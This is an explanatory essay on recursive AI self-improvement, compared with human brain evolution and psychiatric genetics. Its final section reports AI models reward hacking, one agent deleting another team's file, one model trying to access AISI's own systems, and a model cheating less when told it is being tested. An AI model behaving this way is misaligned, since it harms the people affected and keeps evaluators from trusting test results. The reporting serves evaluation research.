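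Ord therefore models self-improvement as a series of rounds. If Aₙ is capability after n rounds, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

where f(Aₙ) is the improvement that a system of capability Aₙ makes in one round. Mathematicians call this a difference equation. It counts rounds, not years, so Ord places it in time by giving each round a length, Tₙ. The first n rounds finish at time

tₙ = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ

Suppose r = 2 and the first doubling takes one year. The continuous equation then gives infinite capability after two years. If improvement instead comes in year-long rounds, each adding the square of the capability at its start, capability rises from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. The doublings come faster and faster, but capability is still finite on any given date. This is true for any f as long as the rounds stay the same length, because only a limited number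 of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions hold. The first, which he calls the Zeno condition, is that the lengths of the rounds, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. The second, which he calls the boundlessness condition, is that capability eventually passes every finite level if the rounds go on for ever.

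The Zeno condition requires more than rounds that keep getting shorter. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the rounds become arbitrarily short, but the total time still grows without limit. A thousand rounds take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is almost the same at first, infinitely many rounds finish within about 101 years.

The boundlessness condition is much easier to meet. It can hold even when each improvement is smaller than the last, since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on eventually passes any level. So a system can reach infinity in finite time through tiny improvements if its rounds shorten fast enough, but even enormous improvements won't get it there if the rounds shorten slightly too slowly.

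So r above 1 can still mean that progress accelerates, but it no longer implies that capability becomes infinite on a particular date. Ord thinks an accelerating system would normally grow faster than exponentially without ever reaching infinity, because generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of machine learning, described a process in 1985 that meets both conditions. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI systems do all the research needed for further doublings. Computers that are twice as fast make the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. These times add up to 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years, by which point speed would have doubled infinitely many times.

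The last column of the table shows what happens if no doubling can take less than three months.

| Doubling | Speed reached | Time this doubling takes without a floor | Years elapsed without a floor | Years elapsed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 4 times | 1 year | 3 | 3 |
| 3rd | 8 times | 6 months | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4th | 16 times | 3 months | 3.75 | 3.75 |
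| 5th | 32 times | 6 weeks | 3.88 | 4 |
| 6th | 64 times | 3 weeks | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| 10th | 1,024 times | 34 hours | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20th | 1 million times | 2 minutes | Just under 4 | 7.75 |

The floor makes no difference through the fourth doubling. After that, speed grows exponentially, doubling every three months, or increasing 16-fold each year. After four years, when the version without a floor reaches infinity, the version with a floor has reached 32 times the original speed. Something similar would happen if every round included a step that faster thinking could not shorten, such as manufacturing the new chips.

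A floor on the time each round takes keeps speed from becoming infinite in a finite time, but still allows very rapid growth. With a three-month floor, speed rises a millionfold in less than eight years, compared with 40 years at the original pace of one doubling every two years. If each round added a fixed amount to speed instead of multiplying it, the floor would make growth linear and much slower.

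Solomonoff's example also assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research. If each needed 50 per cent more than the last, each would take three quarters as long as the one before, and the whole series would take eight years instead of four. If each needed twice as much, every doubling would take two years, so they would never get faster. Ord points out that chip progress has required more and more researchers and money, and that physical limits would eventually stop it.

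The speed-ups could be weaker than Solomonoff's and still meet the Zeno condition. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that the condition holds if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Progress would at first be exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI did more of the work, the generation time would fall and growth would become faster than exponential. Once the generation time could fall no further, growth would be exponential again, but at the pace of machines. Finally, capability would level off as it approached some limit. Even without the accelerating phase, he warns, AI that made research ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year.

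### What does a new model inherit?

Children inherit their parents' genes but nothing their parents learned. The daughter of two mathematicians still has to learn to count, and language and schools only make the learning quicker.

A company can copy a model's parameters, also called weights, like any other file, and even a trillion of them fit on one hard drive. If the next version has the same design, its training can start from that file. R1 could follow DeepSeek-V3 quickly because its training started from V3's pretrained parameters.

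If developers change the size or structure of the network, the old parameters usually no longer fit, and the new model has to start its training from scratch. Developers can still pass on skills through distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the answers of an older one. DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, by training a model with 32 billion parameters each way. The version trained by reinforcement learning solved 47 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, while the version trained on answers from the larger model R1 solved 73 per cent.

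Distillation lets a new model catch up with its teacher quickly, but surpassing the teacher requires something more, such as a better design or further practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. A successor can therefore skip much of its predecessor's learning, but it does not avoid the search for new improvements.

Skills can also pass between competing companies, whereas animal species rarely exchange genes. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil from and worse methods to steal. Inheritance can also spread harm. Ord warns that, under recursive self-improvement, a single AI system with harmful aims could deliberately corrupt all the systems that came after it.

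### Can developers start again?

Natural selection cannot start again with a better design. Every ancestor of a living person survived long enough to reproduce, so each change to the brain had to work in a body that already existed. The nerve to the voice box, for example, runs from the brain down into the chest, loops under a large artery near the heart and comes back up the neck. This route was direct in our fish-like ancestors, which had no necks. As necks evolved, the nerve grew longer, and in a giraffe it now makes a detour of several metres.

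AI developers can abandon a design and keep what they learned from it. Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, which read a passage one word at a time. That year, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which can process all the words of a passage at once during training. Within a few years, most developers had switched, discarding their old models but keeping their data and experimental results. The intermediate designs they tried did not have to be useful in themselves.

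Developers are not completely free, however, because they build chips and software to suit the designs they already use. In 2020, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available chips rather than because it is the best. Neural networks benefited when graphics chips, designed for video games, turned out to be good at the calculations these networks need.

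Suppose a new design needs half as many calculations as a transformer, but today's chips perform those calculations at only a quarter of the speed. It would take twice as long to train as the transformer. New chips might solve the problem, but engineers would need years to design and manufacture them and would have to rewrite much of the software. Data can also put a new design at a disadvantage if a company has collected it in a form that suits only one kind of model.

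A developer who always chose the quickest option would stay with the transformer, much as natural selection got stuck with the appendix. But a company can spend several years and a lot of money on a design that is worse at first. AI that writes software well should make switching even easier, though it can do less to speed up building a factory.

### Slowing the loop down on purpose

Developers also have some choice over how long a generation takes. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and safeguards. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model (one that advances the state of the art) to help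 build more capable successors. Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that stopping completely would be neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down enough to build AI safely.

The waiting period lengthens every generation from now on, unlike the pretraining delay, which lengthens only one. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effects of both with a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run can use what researchers learn in the meantime.

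The wait has a larger effect if developers keep to it throughout the period of rapid progress. A 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. All these figures are very uncertain.

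Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Both estimates come from the same group's model, so their similarity isn't independent confirmation.

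The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits would add only 84 days.

Amodei defends the size of the pretraining delay by pointing out that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because Anthropic could lose much of its lead over a competitor in six weeks while barely changing when dangerous capabilities arrive.

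Amodei describes the waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Ord's model partly supports this. In one version, the speed of research today depends on how capable AI was some fixed time ago, which is roughly what a waiting period would ensure. Growth can then be faster than exponential, but it cannot reach infinity in finite time.

Capability could still grow enormously with a short wait between generations. If each generation doubled capability and the next arrived as soon as the wait ended, a 90-day wait would allow about four doublings a year, or a 16-fold increase. A 14-day wait would allow about 26 doublings, or a more than 60-million-fold increase.

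A wait of the same length matters more as generations get shorter. Fourteen days add about 15 per cent to a three-month generation but double the length of a two-week one. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) therefore suggests combining a rule that AI research must use older models with a cap on the share of computing power used to improve capabilities. The cap would slow progress immediately, while the rule would help mostly later.

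## Are psychiatric disorders a price of human brain evolution?

A larger brain makes birth harder and childhood longer. Some researchers suspect that the genetic changes that enlarged or rewired the human brain also made schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or autism more common. If the risk of these disorders rose as the brain grew, it could have helped to stop that growth. It would also give AI designers some reason to worry that more capable systems might be less stable.

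People with schizophrenia may hear voices, hold fixed beliefs that others cannot make sense of, and lose motivation. Bipolar disorder brings periods of very high and very low mood. Autism is a lifelong difference in how people communicate and experience the world, and many autistic people do not consider it an illness.

Schizophrenia is the hardest psychiatric disorder to explain by evolution. About 1 per cent of people develop it, usually in their late teens or twenties, and on average they have fewer children than other people. Liu, Everall and colleagues (2019), in *Interrogating the Evolutionary Paradox of Schizophrenia*, put its heritability (the share of the variation in risk that comes from genetic differences) at 64 to 80 per cent. Natural selection should therefore have made the genetic variants behind it rare.

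### By-product, threshold or exposure?

The idea that these conditions are a harmful consequence of human brain evolution has three main versions. In the by-product version, a genetic change with both useful and harmful effects spread because the benefit outweighed the harm. In the threshold version, some mental trait is useful up to a point and disabling beyond it, as in the cliff-edge model of newborn head size. People just short of the threshold should then have slightly more children than average.

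In the exposure version, psychiatric disorders come from mutations that bring no benefit. So many genes help build a human brain that new mutations often damage one of them, and selection cannot remove the damage as fast as it arises.

Psychiatric disorders could have limited human brain size only if the harm they caused increased as brains got larger. If each extra cubic centimetre made schizophrenia slightly more common, selection could eventually have stopped favouring larger brains. But harm that came from one old mutation and stayed the same regardless of later changes in brain size would not have stopped further growth.

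The psychiatrist Tim Crow developed the best-known by-product theory in the 1990s. *Recently evolved human-specific methylated regions are enriched in schizophrenia signals* recounts his argument that language and psychosis have a common origin. The two halves of the brain differ more in humans than in other primates, and some patients with schizophrenia had weaker connections between the halves. In 2004, Jonathan Burns made a similar argument about social thinking.

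The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse proposed the threshold version in response to Burns's article, in *Cliff-edged fitness functions and the persistence of schizophrenia* (2004). He suggested that strong selection for social cognition had pushed the human average for this ability close to a point where the system fails in some people. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse compares this to breeding racehorses for speed, which gave them longer, thinner and lighter leg bones that break more easily.

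### Extra genes on an unstable chromosome

The clearest case of a by-product involves a family of genes called NOTCH2NL. In a fetus, stem cells called radial glia produce the neurons of the cortex. Each time one divides, it can make more stem cells or start producing neurons. If the stem cells switch to producing neurons later, there are more of them to do it, so one extra round of doubling could give the cortex twice as many neurons.

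NOTCH2NL genes delay the switch from stem cell to neuron. They began as an incomplete copy of an older gene, NOTCH2. Chimpanzees and gorillas have only broken versions. In our ancestors, a copy became functional and then multiplied, and people now have three working ones. In *Human-specific NOTCH2NL genes affect Notch signaling and cortical neurogenesis* (2018), Fiddes, Lodewijk and colleagues found that all three are highly active in radial glia. Stem cells turned into neurons later when the researchers added NOTCH2NL, and sooner when they deleted it.

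The three genes lie close together on chromosome 1, in a region called 1q21.1, and are nearly identical. When the body makes eggs or sperm, matching chromosomes line up and swap segments. If one copy of NOTCH2NL lines up with a different copy, the swap can delete the stretch between them from one chromosome and duplicate it on the other. Braingeneers, a research group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, says this loss of genetic stability accompanied the larger human neocortex.

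These deletions and duplications affect head size in opposite directions. According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, 72 per cent of people with a deletion have an unusually small head and 42 per cent of those with a duplication have an unusually large one. Both changes also make autism, schizophrenia and other conditions more likely.

Early studies missed the possible role of NOTCH2NL because the reference map of the human genome put the genes in the wrong place. Fiddes and colleagues used a corrected map to re-examine 11 patients, and all nine who had small heads lacked NOTCH2NLA, NOTCH2NLB or both, according to *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*. But the same stretch of chromosome contains other genes, so NOTCH2NL may not be solely responsible. *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*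 reports that one of them, NBPF14, also affects these stem cells.

This is good evidence that one change that probably helped to enlarge the brain also left people more vulnerable. But that change explains only a small part of schizophrenia. *Keeping the balance* cites figures from UK Biobank, a large British health study, which imply that about one person in 3,700 has a deletion in this region and one in 2,300 has a duplication, together 0.07 per cent of people. Even if all of them developed schizophrenia, which is far from true, they would account for only 7 per cent of cases.

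The risk seems to come more from having an unusual number of copies than from having a bigger brain, since deletions increase the risk while making the head smaller. *Evolution of Human Brain Size-Associated NOTCH2NL Genes Proceeds toward Reduced Protein Levels* reports that the genes have since been evolving to make less protein. Selection against overgrowth could explain this, but so could other pressures.

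### Human-accelerated DNA

Other evidence comes from human-accelerated regions, which are stretches of DNA that barely changed over most of mammalian evolution and then changed quickly in our lineage. Many control when and where genes are active. Large sequencing studies have found that autistic people and people with schizophrenia have more variants in these regions than expected. *Genetic mapping and evolutionary analysis of human-expanded cognitive networks* also links genes near these regions to both conditions and to brain networks that expanded in humans.

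This overlap is hard to interpret. A new mutation in a stretch of DNA that controls brain development can disturb that development whether or not the older, human-specific change there made people more vulnerable.

Researchers have also questioned whether common schizophrenia variants are concentrated in DNA that selection favoured. When selection removes a harmful mutation, it also removes harmless variants nearby, and the resulting loss of diversity can look as if a useful mutation had spread. *Genomic insights into schizophrenia* reports that, once researchers allow for this, little evidence remains that selection favoured the common risk variants.

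### Do human connections differ most in schizophrenia?

In *Evolutionary modifications in human brain connectivity associated with schizophrenia* (2019), van den Heuvel, Scholtens and colleagues looked for a link between schizophrenia and the evolution of the brain's wiring. They mapped the connections between 114 areas of the cortex in 58 people and 22 chimpanzees, using scans that track the movement of water along nerve fibres. The two maps were very similar, but 27 connections, or 3.5 per cent of the human total, appeared in at least 60 per cent of the people and in none of the chimpanzees.

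They then compared 48 people with schizophrenia with 43 people without it. On average, the patients had weaker connections in some parts of the brain, and the difference was larger in the 27 human-specific connections than in those humans share with chimpanzees. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, and the pattern also appeared in three other groups of patients.

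It did not appear in depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder, Alzheimer's disease or autism. There was a hint of it in bipolar disorder, but that could easily have been chance.

The repeated result for schizophrenia is impressive, but it depends on how the researchers defined the strength of a connection. They measured how strongly water moves in a single direction, which partly reflects the fatty coating of the fibres. When they counted reconstructed fibres instead, the overlap with schizophrenia disappeared. Among connections that both species have, the size of the human–chimpanzee difference explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in how much schizophrenia affected each connection. The scans show where connections differ in people who already have schizophrenia, so they cannot show that evolving those connections made the disorder more common.

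### Fast-evolving neurons and autism

Genetic evidence linking autism to human brain evolution comes from Starr and Fraser (2025), in *A General Principle of Neuronal Evolution Reveals a Human-Accelerated Neuron Type*. They compared gene activity in more than a million neurons from six species and found that common types of neuron usually evolve more slowly than rare ones. A likely reason is that a harmful change does more damage when it affects more cells.

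The most common type of neuron in the cortex was an exception in humans. These neurons, in the cortex's second and third layers, connect different cortical areas, and their gene activity changed much faster in our lineage than in the chimpanzee's. Among living people, gene activity varies less in these neurons than in any other type, which suggests that selection favoured the changes. If selection had merely stopped constraining these genes, their activity should vary a lot from person to person.

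Starr and Fraser then looked at 233 genes with strong links to autism. In these neurons, the genes showed a fourfold bias towards lower activity in humans than in chimpanzees. Differences in diet, age or tissue handling might have caused this, so they turned to data from small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from fused human and chimpanzee stem cells. Each fused cell contains both genomes, so the human and chimpanzee copies of a gene share the same surroundings, and any consistent difference in their activity has to come from the DNA.

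Among 32 autism-linked genes whose activity changed in the human lineage, the human copy was less active in 27, compared with about 16 expected by chance. Genes whose activity changed in the chimpanzee lineage split about evenly between higher and lower activity.

One of the autism-linked genes, DLG4, shows why lower activity could matter. It is about 2.5 times less active in human neurons than in chimpanzee neurons, so if the normal chimpanzee level is 100, the human level is about 40. Losing one of the gene's two copies, which causes autism in people, would lower a person's level to about 20. A chimpanzee that lost a copy would still have about 50, more than the normal human level. Small disturbances to many such genes could similarly have larger effects in humans than in chimpanzees.

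Starr and Fraser have better evidence that selection lowered the activity of these genes than that it made autism more common. Nobody knows how common autism-like traits are among chimpanzees, and the study sampled only four to seven individuals of each ape species. Its evidence for schizophrenia is weaker, with only 31 linked genes, six of which are also linked to autism. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found the opposite pattern, a clear result for schizophrenia and none for autism. The two studies do not contradict each other because they measured different things, but they also do not confirm a single trade-off behind both conditions.

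The benefit is also unknown. Lower activity might have slowed brain development after birth or helped with language. If larger brains had upset the balance between signals that excite neurons and signals that inhibit them, lower activity might also have restored it. Only this last possibility would link the change directly to brain size.

### Is schizophrenia beyond a cliff edge?

Philipp Mitteroecker helped to develop the cliff-edge model of birth, and in 2024 he and Giuseppe Pierpaolo Merola applied it to schizophrenia. They assumed that fitness rises steadily with some heritable trait, or combination of traits, up to a threshold beyond which a person develops schizophrenia. KLI's *New Paper* (2024) describes the benefits below the threshold as cognitive, linguistic or social.

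In *Schizophrenia Is the Price We Pay for Minds Poised Near the Edge*, published in Psychiatry at the Margins, the psychiatrist Awais Aftab reports that if 1 per cent of people have schizophrenia and it halves their expected number of children, the trait needs to raise everyone else's fitness by only 1.35 per cent for each standard deviation.

This figure comes from a short calculation. If the trait follows a bell curve and 1 per cent of people are beyond the threshold, raising everyone by a hundredth of a standard deviation would push about 27 more people per 100,000 over it. Each would lose half their expected fitness, a total loss of about 13.5. Everyone else would gain 0.000135 each, which also totals about 13.5, so selection would leave the average unchanged.

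Under this model, schizophrenia could therefore persist with very weak selection. The model predicts that people with a higher genetic liability who do not develop schizophrenia should have slightly more children. *Schizophrenia risk and reproductive success* (Lawn, Sallis and colleagues, 2019) tested this in UK Biobank with 101 genetic variants and found no good evidence of an advantage. Doubling the odds of schizophrenia was associated with 0.003 more children, but the plausible range ran from 0.003 fewer to 0.009 more.

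That result does not rule out the model, because the predicted advantage is small. Doubling the odds takes a shift of about 0.27 standard deviations. With an advantage of 0.0135 per standard deviation and an average of 1.8 children, the model predicts about 0.007 more children, which is within the range that Lawn and colleagues found.

Escott-Price and colleagues (2019), in *The Relationship Between Common Variant Schizophrenia Liability and Number of Offspring*, found that women with higher liability had slightly more children, but men with higher liability were more likely to be childless. They concluded that any reproductive advantage was smaller than the loss from schizophrenia itself. Mitteroecker and Merola consider an effect of this size compatible with their model. Family size in a country with contraception is also a poor guide to fitness among early humans.

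In a comment on Psychiatry at the Margins' *The Evolutionary Genetics of Schizophrenia*, Nesse writes that he has put his own explanation on hold because he cannot identify the trait whose usefulness is supposed to increase and then collapse. In childbirth, that trait is the size of the newborn's head, which either fits through the pelvis or doesn't, but nobody has found an equivalent for schizophrenia.

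He now prefers an explanation he calls a "wrenching transition". When people came to depend on language and culture, selection strongly favoured new abilities even if the changes disturbed older systems. He compares this to walking upright, which left people prone to back pain and hernias. Variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia tend to be older than those that lower it, as one would expect if selection has been reducing the harm since.

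### Harmful mutations without a benefit

The exposure version does not depend on a transition or a cliff. Matthew Keller and Geoffrey Miller proposed it in 2006 to resolve what they called the paradox of common, harmful, heritable mental disorders. *The evolution of personality disorders* reports that each person is born with about 70 new mutations and that roughly half of human genes help to build or run the nervous system. Some of those mutations are therefore likely to affect the brain.

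A harmful condition can stay common even though selection acts against every variant that contributes to it, because new mutations replace those that selection removes. This is called mutation-selection balance. Suppose one in every 100,000 copies of a gene acquires a harmful mutation each generation, and each carrier has 1 per cent fewer descendants. Once one in 1,000 copies of the gene is harmful, selection removes harmful copies as fast as new ones appear. If a condition depended on a single such gene, about one person in 500 would carry a harmful copy. If it depended on 5,000 such genes, the average person would carry ten harmful copies.

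Variants with very small effects can also become common by chance before selection removes them. *Genomic insights into schizophrenia* considers this combination of mutation, selection and chance a more general explanation for the common risk variants than a hidden benefit, though it does not rule out a benefit at some places in the genome. *Genomic Variation, Evolvability, and the Paradox of Mental Illness* is more dismissive of such benefits and finds that "Faustian bargain" theories lack empirical support.

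The exposure version gives little reason for brain growth to stop. Chimpanzees have almost the same genes as we do, so tripling the size of the brain can't have tripled the number of genes whose mutations could disturb it.

### What ancient DNA shows

In living people, the genetic variants that increase the risk of schizophrenia are associated, on average, with slightly lower scores on cognitive tests. If schizophrenia resulted from a trade-off for better thinking, those variants should be associated with higher scores. The common variants linked to autism are associated with slightly higher scores. These are small average differences across very large groups, and they can't be used to judge what a particular person with either condition is able to do. But they are evidence against a single trade-off that covers both conditions.

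Ancient DNA can show whether the two sets of variants rose or fell together. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry et al., 2026) studied 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people. Migration can change how common a variant is without any selection, so the study tested for trends over time beyond what the relatedness of these people would predict. An apparent dramatic change in genetic scores for height disappeared after this correction.

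For each trait, they added up the small effects of many variants into a single score. These are the changes over 10,000 years, in standard deviations among people today.

| Genetic score | Change over 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.63 |
| Intelligence-test performance | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Brain volume | No significant change |

Selection therefore seems to have reduced the genetic risk of schizophrenia while favouring variants that are now associated with higher test scores, whereas a simple trade-off would have raised that risk. The change involved a very large number of variants, as the trend in schizophrenia risk disappeared only after Akbari and colleagues excluded 825 regions of the genome.

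In *Recent natural selection conferred protection against schizophrenia by non-antagonistic pleiotropy*, González-Peñas, de Hoyos and colleagues (2023) likewise attribute recent protection against the disorder to variants with several effects that do not work against one another.

Akbari and colleagues warn against reading the scores as a history of intelligence. The effects of the variants were estimated from people in industrial societies, and neither intelligence tests nor schools existed for most of the period studied. Many of the same variants also affect body fat and the risk of diabetes, so selection may have acted on something else. The scores for test performance and schooling had largely stopped rising by about 2,000 years ago, and the score for schooling fell in twentieth-century Iceland. The study followed change within one region, so it cannot be used to compare living populations.

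It also covers only the last 18,000 years. A trade-off could have operated 200,000 years earlier, when human brains were still evolving to be larger, and selection could have been reducing the damage ever since.

### Did psychiatric risk help to stop brain growth?

Even a slight increase in schizophrenia with brain size could have cancelled out an advantage as small as the one that enlarged hominin brains, and so stopped their growth. Those brains grew by less than 0.01 cc per generation on average. They would have grown by about 0.8 cc per generation even if selection had favoured larger brains only as weakly as it favours the trait in Mitteroecker and Merola's model, assuming that the standard deviation of brain size is 120 cc and half the variation is genetic.

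But little evidence suggests that the risk depends on brain size. At 1q21.1, the risk is higher with a smaller head as well as with a larger one. Van den Heuvel and colleagues' evidence is about particular connections, and Starr and Fraser's is about the activity of particular genes. Khaitovich, Lockstone and colleagues (2008), in *Metabolic changes in schizophrenia and human brain evolution*, come closest to linking the risk to size. They found that some genes involved in the brain's energy supply changed during human evolution and are also altered in schizophrenia, and they suggested that human brains may have reached their metabolic limit. That could explain the overlap, but they did not show that a larger brain would make schizophrenia more common.

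Liu and colleagues speculate that risk variants for schizophrenia stopped accumulating between 150,000 and 100,000 years ago, close to Stibel's date for the peak in brain size. The timing is at best weak evidence of a link, because neither date is precise and language and social life may have been changing at the same time.

More recent history suggests that selection can change psychiatric risk without changing brain size. Over the last 10,000 years, the genetic score for schizophrenia fell while the score for brain volume showed no clear trend. The DNA therefore provides no evidence that smaller brains lowered the risk, although skulls do seem to have shrunk in that period. It is also unclear whether the shrinkage was genetic, since the brain volume score is based on imperfect studies and could have missed a real change.

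Psychiatric risk therefore probably accompanied the evolution of the human brain but did little to stop its growth. The instability at 1q21.1 is a by-product of genes that seem to have enlarged the cortex, and the rewiring of the cortex may have had other by-products. However, the large number of genes that a brain depends on is enough to explain most of the inherited risk of schizophrenia.

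## Do AI systems become less stable as they become more capable?

The comparison between AI and psychiatric disorders concerns how complex systems fail, and does not imply that machines can be ill. If rapid changes to the human brain left people more prone to schizophrenia, AI systems might also develop faults that get worse as the systems become more capable, or as developers change them faster. This would matter for recursive self-improvement because a faulty system would help build its successor.

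An AI system can be unstable in the sense that it gives different answers to the same question. It can also reliably do something its developers did not want, such as cheating on a task.

### Random errors and consistent errors

Bathroom scales that always add three kilograms have a consistent error, which statisticians call bias. Scales that show a different weight each time have a random error, called variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this distinction to study how AI models fail. They gave a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

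average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers spread around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". The table shows three imaginary models answering a question whose correct answer is 100.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Incoherence |
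|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 half the time, 110 half the time | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 half the time, 120 half the time | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. In most experiments, they collected at least 30 answers to each question. For programming tasks, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed.

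The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but clearly more incoherent. This difference may still be due more to the questions than to the models, since a long argument can make several wrong answers look plausible, while a short one supports only one or two. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Claude Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning therefore does not seem to cause incoherence by itself.

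In a summary published in February 2026, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and incoherence "inconsistent". Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate, and their errors on easy questions were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, errors tended to become more incoherent with size, but this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a step-by-step method for finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

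### A more reliable model can look more incoherent

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias, so it can rise even as total error falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 80 and a variance of 20, while a large one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4. Incoherence rises from 20 to 80 per cent, although both kinds of error are far smaller in the large model. Most people would call the large model more stable because its answers vary less.

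As Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, the measure also needs a correct answer to compare with, so it is of little use for studying open-ended goals. A model could pass every test and still behave badly in a situation that nobody tested. Variation also isn't always an error, since a good poker player bluffs unpredictably and a writer may want ten different drafts. The models in the study date from the summer of 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the much more capable systems of late 2026.

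Random errors can be reduced easily by combining several attempts. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, variance was inversely proportional to the size of the group. Averaging ten answers from the large model in the example would cut its variance from 4 to 0.4 and its total error from 5 to 1.4. Averaging can't undo an agent's action, such as deleting a file, but researchers can often repeat an experiment.

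Averaging does not reduce bias. If a thousand copies of a model all misread a result in the same way, they will agree with one another and still be wrong. Consistent errors are therefore a greater worry than random ones when copies of one model do much of the research.

### Does cheating rise with capability?

One consistent fault is reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the check on a task without properly doing the task. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published reward-hacking rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan tested each model in 25 scenarios and repeated every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

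| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable public models and have some of the lowest cheating rates, which suggests that capability by itself does not make models cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated less often than the earlier Opus 5. The estimates are rough (the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent), but a gap between 1 and 60 per cent is far too large to be due to chance.

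*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in which models try to find a hidden code by hacking a simulated network. Every model broke the rules some of the time, but AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it did so. AISI infers that the rate depends heavily on how a company trains its models. It also points out that a more capable model can do more harm even if it breaks the rules no more often. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

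A low score may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task designed to tempt them into a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference, with rates of 57 and 53 per cent. The study took a few days and used one task, and it doesn't show that Fable 5.2 recognised Gray Swan's scenarios. But if newer models behave better when they recognise a test, developers will find it harder to know how they behave outside tests.

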